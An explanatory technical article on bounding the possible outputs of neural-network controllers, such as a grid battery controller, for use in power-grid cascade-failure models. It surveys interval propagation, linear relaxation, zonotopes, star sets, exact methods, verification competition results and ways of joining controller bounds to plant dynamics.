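# Bounding what neural controllers could do, for use in models of cascading infrastructure failure

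## What is a behavior envelope, and why would an infrastructure model need one?

A neural controller is a trained neural network that maps measured states of a physical system to control actions. A behavior envelope is a set guaranteed to contain every action the network can output within a stated range of conditions. Envelopes are especially useful to engineers who simulate how failures spread through a power grid, because their simulations drive equipment into conditions that the network's training may never have covered, and the outcome can depend on what the controller does there.

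A battery on a grid will serve as a running example. Grid frequency, nominally 50 Hz in Europe, rises when generators supply more power than customers draw and falls when they supply less. A battery can steady it by charging or discharging quickly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to do this in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, and tested some of its operating points on a laboratory converter. The network takes six inputs: the battery's charge, the grid's power imbalance, the frequency deviation, the local voltage, the battery's reactive power (which supports voltage), and an estimate of how far the converter is from electrical instability. In a simulated run of 50 decisions, the largest frequency deviation was 0.73 Hz without the battery and 0.44 Hz with it.

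Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. In a simplified form of the battery model, the plant is one equation for the frequency deviation Δf:

Δf(t+1) = Δf(t) + (Δt / 2H) · (ΔP(t) − D·Δf(t) − a(t))

Here Δt is the time between decisions, H measures the grid's inertia, D measures its damping, and ΔP is generation minus demand. The action a is the power the battery draws from the grid, negative when it discharges. The controller computes a from the current state, the plant turns a into the next state, and that state goes back into the controller, forming a closed loop. A state region is the set of states a bound applies to, often a box such as "frequency deviation between −0.2 and 0.2 Hz, charge between 20% and 80%". The horizon is the number of control steps the bound covers.

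A cascade model simulates how one component's failure shifts load to others and may make them fail too. Suppose a transmission line trips in the simulation, and the modeler needs to predict how a battery controlled by a neural network will respond. The modeler could run the network at the simulated state, but that state is partly a guess, since nobody knows the battery's exact charge or the exact load at the moment of a future fault. If a slightly different charge would have switched the battery from discharging to charging and overloaded the next line, the simulation would miss that cascade. A behavior envelope instead covers every action the controller could take over the whole range of uncertainty.

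### What samples miss

An alternative that takes less computation is to draw many states from the region, run the network at each, and record the smallest and largest action. For an ordinary network, whose output varies continuously with its input, the true range of a single action over a box is an unbroken interval. The sampled minimum and maximum always fall inside that interval, so they form an inner estimate of it. More samples can only widen the estimate toward the true range, and the samples alone can't be used to determine how much of the range is still missing. If the network has a sharp spike that occupies one millionth of the region, 100,000 uniform random samples will miss it about 90% of the time.

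For neural networks trained on power-grid problems, the worst case found by sampling can fall far short of the true one. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the cheapest generator outputs for a given pattern of demand. These networks compute setpoints outside a feedback loop, but the question of whether sampling finds the worst case is the same. The researchers recorded the worst violation of generator limits across 100,000 sampled demand patterns, then solved an optimization problem to find the exact worst case.

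| Test grid (number of nodes) | Loads (network inputs) | Worst violation in samples (MW) | True worst violation (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

With three inputs, sampling nearly finds the worst case. With 199 it finds about an eighth of it. The grids differ in more than their number of inputs, so the table does not isolate the effect of dimension, but theory points the same way. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many simulated trajectories it takes to recover, to within a distance r, the set of states a system can end up in. In the worst case, and up to logarithmic factors, any method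 that works only from independent random endpoints needs a number of samples proportional to

(e^(μT) · R / 2r)^n

where n is the number of state variables, R the size of the starting region, T the horizon, and μ a bound on how fast neighboring trajectories separate. Wherever the result applies, the quantity in parentheses exceeds 8. Six state variables, as in the battery controller, then give a factor of at least 8⁶, or about 262,000, and for systems that spread trajectories apart the number also grows exponentially with the horizon. Systems that pull trajectories together need fewer. Steering the samples toward extremes helps without curing the problem: in robot-arm experiments by Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, an earlier version of the same work, targeted sampling improved accuracy, but accuracy still deteriorated as variables were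 added.

Many sampling methods come with a guarantee, typically that, with high confidence, the estimated set misses at most a small fraction ε of the probability. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues point out that this limits how often the system leaves the estimated set, but not how far outside it goes. Cascade models seem to face a further difficulty, because ε refers to the distribution the samples came from, and a cascade carries a grid into states that are rare in ordinary operation.

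Samples can support a guarantee if there is also a limit on how fast the network's output can change between them. If the output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within distance d of some sample, then the true maximum is at most the sampled maximum plus L·d. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) proposes enlarging the sampled bound in this way, but notes that a tight value of L can be hard to compute. The number of samples needed is also a problem, since a grid with 100 points along each of six axes has a trillion points.

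Sampling can still show that an action is possible, because a single sampled state in which the battery charges during a frequency dip proves that this can happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this search for counterexamples falsification, and notes that finding none proves nothing about correctness. Proving that an action cannot occur requires an outer bound, which is a set that contains every action the controller can take.

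### Reachable sets and sound bounds

Write f for the plant and π for the controller. The closed loop is then a single map, in the notation of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) = g(x(t))

The calculation starts from a state region X₀. The reachable set after one step, X₁ = g(X₀), contains every state the closed loop can reach from X₀ in that step. Applying g again gives X₂, and so on to the horizon. Computing these sets exactly is intractable for nonlinear plants under neural control, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes, so tools instead compute an over-approximation X̂ₜ ⊇ Xₜ, usually a set with a simple shape.

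A bound is sound if no real behavior within the stated assumptions can violate it. Soundness carries over from step to step. If X̂ₜ contains Xₜ, and X̂ₜ₊₁ contains everything that g can produce from X̂ₜ, then X̂ₜ₊₁ must contain Xₜ₊₁. The bound is guaranteed only under the stated assumptions. The definition in *Closing the Loop* (2026) shows roughly what an analyst has to fix in advance: the initial states, the equations of the plant, the admissible disturbances, the network, the length and number of time steps, and the states that count as unsafe.

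"Guarantee" often means something weaker than this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 100% stability for their battery controller because a correction step replaces any unstable command with a stable one before the converter executes it. However, a second neural network, with a validation accuracy of 99.64%, determines which commands are stable. The correction may well be a good safeguard, but it is only as reliable as that classifier, so the result is not sound in the sense used here.

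Soundness comes with excess width, which is how much wider the over-approximation is than the true set. For a single quantity, it is the width of the computed interval minus the width of the true one. If the battery's true actions over some region run from −8.2 to 8.1 MW and a tool returns −8.5 to 8.5 MW, the excess width is 0.7 MW. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the term "excess conservatism" for the coarse sets that result from applying one-step bounds repeatedly.

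If the set computed from sound bounds contains no unsafe states, the system is safe under the assumptions. If it contains some, the danger may be real or the bounds may be too wide, and in practice the two are hard to tell apart. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, found no violation of generator power limits in 5,000 test cases for one network on a 118-node grid, while the certified upper bound on the violation was 6.06 per unit (multiples of a reference power). Some of that gap could be behavior that the tests missed, and some could be looseness in the bound, since a time limit stopped the certification before it had fully converged.

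### A box, a slanted band and a tube

People use "the bound on the controller" to mean at least three different things. The simplest is a box of possible outputs. For the battery, the box runs from −8.5 to 8.5 MW over the whole state region, but it does not show which action goes with which state.

Bounds that depend on the state keep that connection. Li and colleagues describe a tool that returns, besides a box, a linear function below the network and another above it, both valid everywhere in the region. For an invented battery whose state region is a frequency deviation within ±0.2 Hz, these might read

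40·Δf − 0.5 ≤ a ≤ 40·Δf + 0.5

with a in megawatts and Δf in hertz. Taken over the whole region, this band spans the same −8.5 to 8.5 MW as the box. At a deviation of −0.2 Hz, though, it leaves only −8.5 to −7.5 MW, so the battery must be discharging hard, which is what a low frequency calls for. The box would also permit charging at 8.5 MW, which would deepen the dip. Either object can serve as a behavior envelope, since both bound actions, but they tell a cascade model very different things.

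A tube is a bound on states over time, and computing it requires a model of the plant as well as the controller. Suppose that each megawatt the battery draws lowers the frequency by 0.01 Hz per step, with no imbalance and negligible damping. The band above then confines the deviation to ±0.125 Hz after one step and ±0.080 Hz after two, and this sequence of ranges is the tube. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding actions and bounding states. It bounds the controller's output at the start of a control interval, holds the action constant, moves the plant's states forward to the end of the interval, and repeats. A tube for one battery on one fixed grid model is of limited use in a cascade model, where the grid changes every time a line trips. An envelope on actions remains valid after such changes as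 long as the battery's measured state stays inside the region.

### The envelope that costs nothing

Every actuator has physical limits, and those limits are already a sound envelope. In the controller of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, active power must lie between −Pmax and Pmax, the converter's rating, and the network's last layer squashes its output into the allowed range. The bound would hold for a network with random weights, in any state whatever, and nobody has to analyze the network to get it. For the invented battery, with a rating of 10 MW and samples that ran from −7.9 to 7.6 MW, the intervals nest like this:

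sampled [−7.9, 7.6] ⊆ true [−8.2, 8.1] ⊆ computed [−8.5, 8.5] ⊆ actuator [−10, 10]

Computing an envelope is useful only to the extent that the envelope is narrower than the actuator limits. Here the box narrows the range only slightly, from 20 MW to 17 MW. The state-dependent band narrows it to 1 MW at any given frequency, so most of the benefit in this example comes from linking the action to the state.

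Sound bounds can also be far looser than the actuator limits. For one network on a 793-node grid, Giraud and colleagues obtained a certified bound on the generator power violation of 3,820 per unit, while the largest violation found in testing was 0.75. They note that generator setpoints can be "readily clamped" to their limits. The analysis can apply the same limits, because the overlap of two sound bounds is also sound. A tool's bound should therefore be judged by whether, and by how much, it narrows the range already set by the actuator limits.

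### States the network never trained on

A state is off-distribution if it is unlike the states in the network's training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained their stability classifier on voltages between 100 and 200 V, so a fault that pulled the voltage down to 80 V would create an off-distribution state. The controller uses the classifier's estimate as one of its inputs, so an unreliable estimate would directly affect the battery's action. Manganaris and colleagues note in their survey that learned controllers are well known for generalizing poorly to off-distribution states.

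A sound bound can cover states that were absent from the training data. Once training ends, the network is a fixed formula with a definite output for every input. The methods for bounding it analyze this formula without using the training data, so the bound holds for every state inside the region, provided that the deployed system matches the one analyzed. The envelope therefore covers the 80 V state if the region includes it, but not if the analyst stopped at 100 V.

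A correct envelope can include bad behavior, such as the battery charging at full power during a frequency dip. Covering a larger region of inputs can also make the envelope wider, because networks tend to misbehave toward the edges of their training range. Venzke and colleagues found their worst cases at the boundary of the input range, which let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. When they narrowed that range to between 68% and 92% on three grids, every worst case they measured fell to less than a fifth of its original size. A cascade modeler still has reason to extend the region well past normal operation, accepting a wider envelope so that it applies when the grid is failing.

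## How can every possible output of a network be bounded?

A typical neural controller computes its action in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, z. The most studied activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU unit is active when z is positive, passing z on unchanged, and inactive when z is negative, outputting 0. Weighted sums are easy to bound, so the difficulty in bounding the network's output comes from the bend in ReLU at zero.

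A network with one input and two such units is enough to show how the methods differ:

N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x in [−1, 1]

Between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and N(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. Between 0 and 1, both units are active and N(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. So the true range is [0, 1].

### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. The lower limit of a weighted sum combines the lower limits of the terms with positive weights and the upper limits of the terms with negative weights. The upper limit does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as z rises, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of the unit's output. In the example:

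- x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2]
- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]
- N(x) lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

This bound is sound but three times as wide as the true range. N could equal 2 only if ReLU(x + 1) were 2, which requires x = 1, and ReLU(x) were 0, which requires x ≤ 0. For N to equal −1, x would have to be −1 in one unit and 1 in the other. Each unit's interval is exact, but it doesn't record which x produced which value, so the subtraction combines extremes that cannot occur together. In a deep network this happens again at every layer, starting from limits that are already too wide.

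Interval propagation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses it during training to steer a network toward weights that keep even these crude bounds narrow. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) applies layer-by-layer intervals to controllers. Its method works for any activation function that never decreases, including the smooth S-shaped functions that the paper describes as common in controllers for complex nonlinear plants.

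### Linear relaxation

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that encloses each activation function between two straight lines. This lets it carry bounds through the network as linear expressions in the input x instead of as fixed numbers.

Drawing the lines requires limits l and u on the unit's input z. If both limits are on the same side of zero, the unit is stable: it behaves as a single straight line over the whole region and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and Li and colleagues give these lines in their tutorial:

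α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

In the example, the input to ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2], so that unit is stable and equals x + 1 exactly. The input to ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], so that unit is unstable, with αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x) enters N with a minus sign, which means that its lower line gives the upper bound on N and its upper line gives the lower bound:

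- N(x) ≤ (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α
- N(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

The range is [0, 2] with α = 0 and [0, 1] with α = 1, which is exact. The improvement over intervals comes from partly or wholly cancelling the two terms in x before substituting numbers for x.

In a larger network the calculation runs backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units. Each unit is replaced with one of its two lines, chosen by the sign of its weight. Each line is a function of the unit's z, which is a weighted sum of units one layer earlier, so the substitution can be repeated until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a slanted band like the earlier one for the battery. The same procedure works for other functions. Where a sine curve bends downward, for example, the chord between the ends of the interval lies below it and a tangent lies above.

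Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but no single choice is best everywhere. Slope 1 was right for N. For −ReLU(x) on the same region, however, slope 1 gives an upper bound of 1, while slope 0 gives the true maximum of 0. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore tuned the slopes by gradient ascent, a variant known as α-CROWN. The tuning can stop at any time and the bound will still be sound.

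One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, according to Li and colleagues. The full computation takes longer because the limits l and u must first be computed for every unit. The simple method that gives the tightest limits is to run the same procedure on the part of the network that feeds each unit. Tuning the slopes adds more time because it repeats the passes many times.

The bounds lose precision at the unstable units. The upper line is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −l·u/(u − l). The gap is 0.5 when z runs from −1 to 1 and 5 when it runs from −10 to 10. The weights of later layers then multiply these gaps. A wider state region makes more units unstable and each gap larger, so an envelope that reaches far past normal operation is likely to have more excess width.

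### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools carry a set, such as a zonotope, through the network instead of a pair of lines. A zonotope is a center point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Quantities that share a coefficient vary together, so the set preserves dependencies between units, and between outputs if the controller has more than one.

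In the example, let x = e₁, with e₁ between −1 and 1. Then ReLU(x + 1) is exactly 1 + e₁. A zonotope cannot have a bend, so the usual treatment encloses ReLU(x) between two parallel lines, x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and adds a new coefficient e₂ for the position between them:

- ReLU(x) = 1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4
- N(x) = (1 + e₁) − (1/4 + e₁/2 + e₂/4) = 3/4 + e₁/2 − e₂/4

A zonotope gives the range [0, 1.5]. Its lower line must be parallel to the upper one, so the lower line's slope α is 1/2 and the upper bound is 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Passing a zonotope through a weighted sum takes little computation, but each unstable unit adds a coefficient, and the parallel lines give looser bounds than a well-chosen α.

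A star set also has a center, vectors and coefficients, but it allows any linear constraints on the coefficients. Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019) applied star sets to networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. For an unstable unit, a star set can combine the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, where y stands for the value of ReLU(x). These constraints form a triangle around the bent line. Maximizing and minimizing x + 1 − y under them gives [0, 1], with no slope to choose. But finding a limit now requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, instead of adding up terms.

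Triangles lose precision too, because each one covers a single unit. If a network subtracts two identical copies of ReLU(x), the true output is always 0. But one copy can be at the top of its triangle while the other is at the bottom, so the computed bound is [−0.5, 0.5]. A tool can make the calculation exact by splitting the star set at z = 0 and treating the active and inactive cases separately, but every unstable unit can double the number of sets.

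Some methods compromise between the exact and relaxed versions. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which can represent a ReLU exactly because they add coefficients that can only be −1 or 1. The user limits the number of these coefficients. To stay within the limit, the method ranks the unstable units by the area of their triangles and relaxes some of them.

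### Exact methods

Mixed-integer programming is optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used it to analyze networks exactly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write out an encoding that gives each unit a switch variable, s, equal to 0 when the unit is active and 1 when it is inactive. For ReLU(x) in the example, with y for the unit's output and r for the part it cuts off, the constraints are:

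- x = y − r, with y ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0
- y ≤ 1 − s and r ≤ s

If s = 0, then r = 0 and y = x. If s = 1, then y = 0 and x = −r, so x cannot be positive. A solver that minimizes and maximizes x + 1 − y over both settings finds the exact range, [0, 1]. The constants in the second line are limits on the unit's input, here 1 in each direction. Tools usually get these limits from one of the faster methods above. Tighter limits make the problem easier to solve.

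Branch and bound alternates between bounding and splitting. It computes a cheap bound over the whole region, and if that bound is too loose, it splits the region and bounds each piece. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, described several earlier methods in these terms. Splitting the example at x = 0 and using intervals gives:

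- on [−1, 0]: [0, 1] − [0, 0] = [0, 1]
- on [0, 1]: [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2]

The union is [0, 2]. Splitting corrects the lower limit but not the upper one, because both units still vary with x on the right-hand piece and the interval calculation treats them as independent. Cutting the region into pieces of width h gives [0, 1 + h], so the excess width shrinks only in proportion to h. Splitting the region in half helps linear relaxation much more, because neither unit is unstable on either half. The upper and lower bounds are then both x + 1 on the left and 1 on the right, whatever the value of α.

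The tool α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. Li and colleagues describe a version for control problems that first searches for a counterexample, then tries linear relaxation without splitting, and only then splits the input region. It splits only the pieces it has not yet settled. It can split each of these along the input for which the slope of the linear bound times the piece's width along that input is largest, since that split is likely to help most. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once. If time runs out, the loosest bound among the pieces is still a sound bound for the whole region.

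Results on one set of networks show how much the combination matters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on standard questions about whether a network's outputs satisfy a given property. One group of questions concerns ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In this group, 139 of the properties are true.

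| Method | Tool | True ACAS Xu properties proved (of 139) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized linear relaxation, no splitting | SuperSimple | 54 |
| Intervals with input splitting | Agate | 85 |
| Zonotopes with splitting | CORA | 137 |
| Star sets, several levels of precision | nnenum | 139 |
| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | α,β-CROWN | 139 |

The tools differ in engineering as well as in method, and Agate is an early prototype. Still, combining splitting with good relaxation worked much better than using either alone.

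### Why the pieces multiply

Xiang and Johnson divide each input's range into segments and form one cell for every combination of segments. With M segments for each of n inputs there are Mⁿ cells, so the number of cells grows in the same way as the number of points in a sampling grid. Halving the cells' width in every direction multiplies their number by 2ⁿ, which is 64 for the battery's six inputs and about 8 × 10⁵⁹ for the 199 inputs of the largest power-grid network described earlier.

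Splitting selectively, as α,β-CROWN does, often avoids most of this growth, because large areas need few splits and some inputs hardly affect the output. It doesn't remove the worst case, in which the output depends on every input everywhere.

The alternative is to split on units instead of inputs, fixing one unstable unit at a time as active or inactive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds these choices into linear bounds. The number of inputs then matters less directly, but n unstable units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by postponing the choice for each unit until the search requires it. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, many units never required a choice.

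### Why no shortcut is likely

Katz and colleagues also argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within given linear limits, for example whether the battery can charge at more than 5 MW while the frequency is below −0.1 Hz. A correct "yes" to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly if the right evidence is supplied, but no known algorithm answers every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

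Sälzer and Lange agreed with the conclusion but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the proof. The first half must show that a "yes" answer is quick to check. The original argument used the input itself as evidence, without showing that a suitable input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units. Once that list is fixed, the network is linear, so a linear program can answer the question in polynomial time.

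The other half shows that a network can encode a famously hard problem, 3-SAT: can a set of true-or-false variables satisfy a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c"? With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit evaluates a clause:

or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

A clause evaluates to 0 if all three of its terms are 0 and to 1 if at least one of them is 1. The negation of a variable a is 1 − a, and the sum of the clauses is the number that hold. A tool that could always find the exact maximum of such a network over inputs of 0 or 1 could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem. But a network's inputs are real numbers, and if every variable is set to one half, every clause evaluates to 1 even when the formula has no solution. The construction needs extra units to exclude such values, and the original proof went wrong in this part.

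The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a controller shallow does not avoid it. Keeping the number of ReLU units below a fixed limit does avoid it in principle, because it limits how many combinations of active and inactive units must be checked. Keeping the number of inputs small helps less. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) translates a hard graph problem, finding a group of k mutually connected nodes, into a question about a two-layer network whose number of inputs grows in proportion to k. Known algorithms for the graph problem slow down steeply as k rises, which suggests that exact verification will do the same as the number of inputs rises, even for very shallow networks.

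NP-completeness is a worst-case result. It makes a method that is fast on every network very unlikely, but it is little guide to how hard it is to bound the outputs of any particular controller. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools answered all 100 questions correctly.

### How large a network can tools handle?

Eleven teams entered the competition in 2026, up from eight in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier contest. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table shows its results on seven groups of questions, which Ladner and colleagues list with the size of each network.

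| Networks | Inputs | Parameters | Region covered | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 275 | ring-shaped parts of the state space | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates (cersyve) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | part of the state space | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | whole input square | 32 of 32 |
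| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 150,528 | 138 million | changes to pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The headline figure of 138 million parameters is a poor guide to what can be proved about a controller, because the proofs behind it cover only inputs close to a single image, where many units are likely to be stable. A behavior envelope has to cover a wide range of states, and even tiny networks can be hard to bound over such a range. The stability networks have only 275 parameters, and 68 of their 80 properties are true. α,β-CROWN and the runner-up, Vibecheck, proved all 68, but no other tool proved any. The lattice networks reach 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and most of their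 weights are zero.

The most relevant rows for a battery controller are probably the safety certificates and ACAS Xu, which have few inputs and cover wide regions. In the original ACAS Xu experiments, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

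Some of the scores deserve caution. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, compared with the winner's 123. The designers of that test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the test can hardly expose a tool that wrongly declares properties true, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Across the main track, the organizers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 58 from nnenum, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A sound method can be implemented incorrectly, so an analyst who depends on a bound has reason to check it with a second tool.

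Questions in the competition have yes-or-no answers, but an analyst can find an envelope's numerical limits by asking a series of them. To find an upper limit on the battery's action, the analyst asks whether it always stays below 0 MW, then below −5 MW if the answer is yes or 5 MW if it is no, and continues halving the remaining interval. Starting from actuator limits of ±10 MW, eight questions locate the maximum to within 0.1 MW and another eight locate the minimum, if the tool can answer them all. If the tool times out on a question, the last limit it proved still holds.

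## What is lost when the controller is replaced by its output range?

To find out which states the closed loop can reach, an analyst has to put the bound on the controller into the plant's equations. The simplest way is to take the controller's output range over the current state region and let the plant receive any action in that range, whatever the state. For the invented battery, each megawatt drawn lowers the frequency by 0.01 Hz per step, so the next deviation is Δf − 0.01a. If Δf can be anywhere within ±0.2 Hz and a anywhere within ±8.5 MW, the next deviation lies within ±0.285 Hz, compared with ±0.125 Hz using the slanted band.

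Both results are sound, but with the band the deviation must shrink, while with the range it may grow by more than 40%, to 0.285 Hz. That would require the battery to discharge at 8.5 MW while the frequency was 0.2 Hz too high, and this battery discharges that hard only when the frequency is low.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, compare three ways of joining a controller to a plant:

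- The range method feeds the whole output range to the plant as an unknown input.
- The face method bounds the action separately on each face of the state box.
- The composition method keeps the action as a function of the state and substitutes it into the plant's equations before computing any limits.

### One stable system, three answers

Their example is small enough to work by hand. It has two states that change continuously, and ẋ stands for the rate of change of x:

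ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₂

ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2x₂ + u

In matrix form this is ẋ = Ax + Bu, with A = [−2 1; 1 −2] and B = [0; 1]. The controller is the linear formula u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. Its range is easy to compute exactly, so any imprecision comes from the way the controller is joined to the plant. The plant returns to zero by itself, but the controller speeds up the decay of its slowest motion from e^(−t) to e^(−3t).

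The task is to find an invariant box, |x₁| ≤ ξ₁ and |x₂| ≤ ξ₂, that a trajectory never leaves once inside. A continuous trajectory can leave only through a face, so it is enough to check that the velocity on each face never points outward. Only two faces need checking because opposite faces behave alike.

On the right-hand face, x₁ = ξ₁ and ẋ₁ is at most −2ξ₁ + ξ₂. The action u does not appear in this bound, so all three methods give the same condition, ξ₁/ξ₂ ≥ 1/2. They differ on the top face, where x₂ = ξ₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁ − 2ξ₂ + u.

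At the middle of the top face, where x₁ = 0, the range method allows u = 3ξ₂, which is in the output range because the controller takes that action at the middle of the bottom face. This gives ẋ₂ = −2ξ₂ + 3ξ₂ = ξ₂, which is positive, so the trajectory leaves the box. The same thing happens in a box of any size or shape, so the method finds no invariant box.

The face method fixes x₂ at ξ₂, so the action is −3x₁ − 3ξ₂, which is at most 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂. Then ẋ₂ is at most ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ + 3ξ₁ − 3ξ₂ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, which is zero or negative if ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/4.

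The composition method substitutes the controller first, which gives ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 5x₂. On the top face this is at most 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂, so the condition becomes ξ₁/ξ₂ ≤ 5/2.

The face method loses precision because x₁ appears twice, with coefficient 1 in the plant and −3 in the controller. The method takes the worst value of each term separately, as if x₁ were ξ₁ in the plant and −ξ₁ in the controller, so the magnitudes of the coefficients add up to 4. Composition adds the coefficients first, which leaves a magnitude of 2. Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic inside a network for the same reason.

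The last row of the table repeats the calculation with the controller switched off.

| Method | Largest possible ẋ₂ on the top face | Invariant boxes found (ξ₁/ξ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ | none |
| Face | 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 1/2 to 5/4 |
| Composition | 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ | 1/2 to 5/2 |
| No controller, u = 0 | ξ₁ − 2ξ₂ | 1/2 to 2 |

The controller makes the system settle three times as fast, but the range method cannot prove any of the guarantees that the plant had without it. Even the face method certifies fewer boxes than are certified for the plant alone.

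### The controller as an adversary

Jafarpour and colleagues write that the range method "essentially treats neural networks controllers as adversaries". The method assumes that any action the controller could take somewhere in the region is available everywhere in it, so the bound has to cover an opponent who picks the most harmful action at each moment. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) object on the same grounds in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, arguing that, except in pathological cases, no controller would apply both of its extremes at every state.

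A controller that corrects deviations strongly also has a wide output range, so replacing it with that range allows larger worst-case disturbances. If the controller in the example were u = −k·x₂, raising the gain k would increase the largest ratio certified by composition, 2 + k, but reduce the largest certified by the range method, 2 − k. Once k exceeds 1.5, the range method certifies no box.

A bare range is likely to produce false alarms in a cascade model. Given only "−8.5 to 8.5 MW", the model has to allow for a battery that charges during every dip and discharges during every surge. The real controller might have prevented some of the resulting simulated line trips. The range method misses no real failure that the assumptions cover, but it can make real failures hard to distinguish from ones that cannot happen.

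The output range alone is enough when the plant can withstand the worst action in it. If an actuator in the example limits the action to ±U, the box with ξ₁ = U/3 and ξ₂ = 2U/3 is invariant whatever the controller does, because even the most harmful action cannot push the state outward on any face. The range method can't show that the state ever returns to zero, but some questions can be answered without showing that. For a single small battery on a large grid, the actuator limits alone may well be enough.

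### Keeping the action tied to the state

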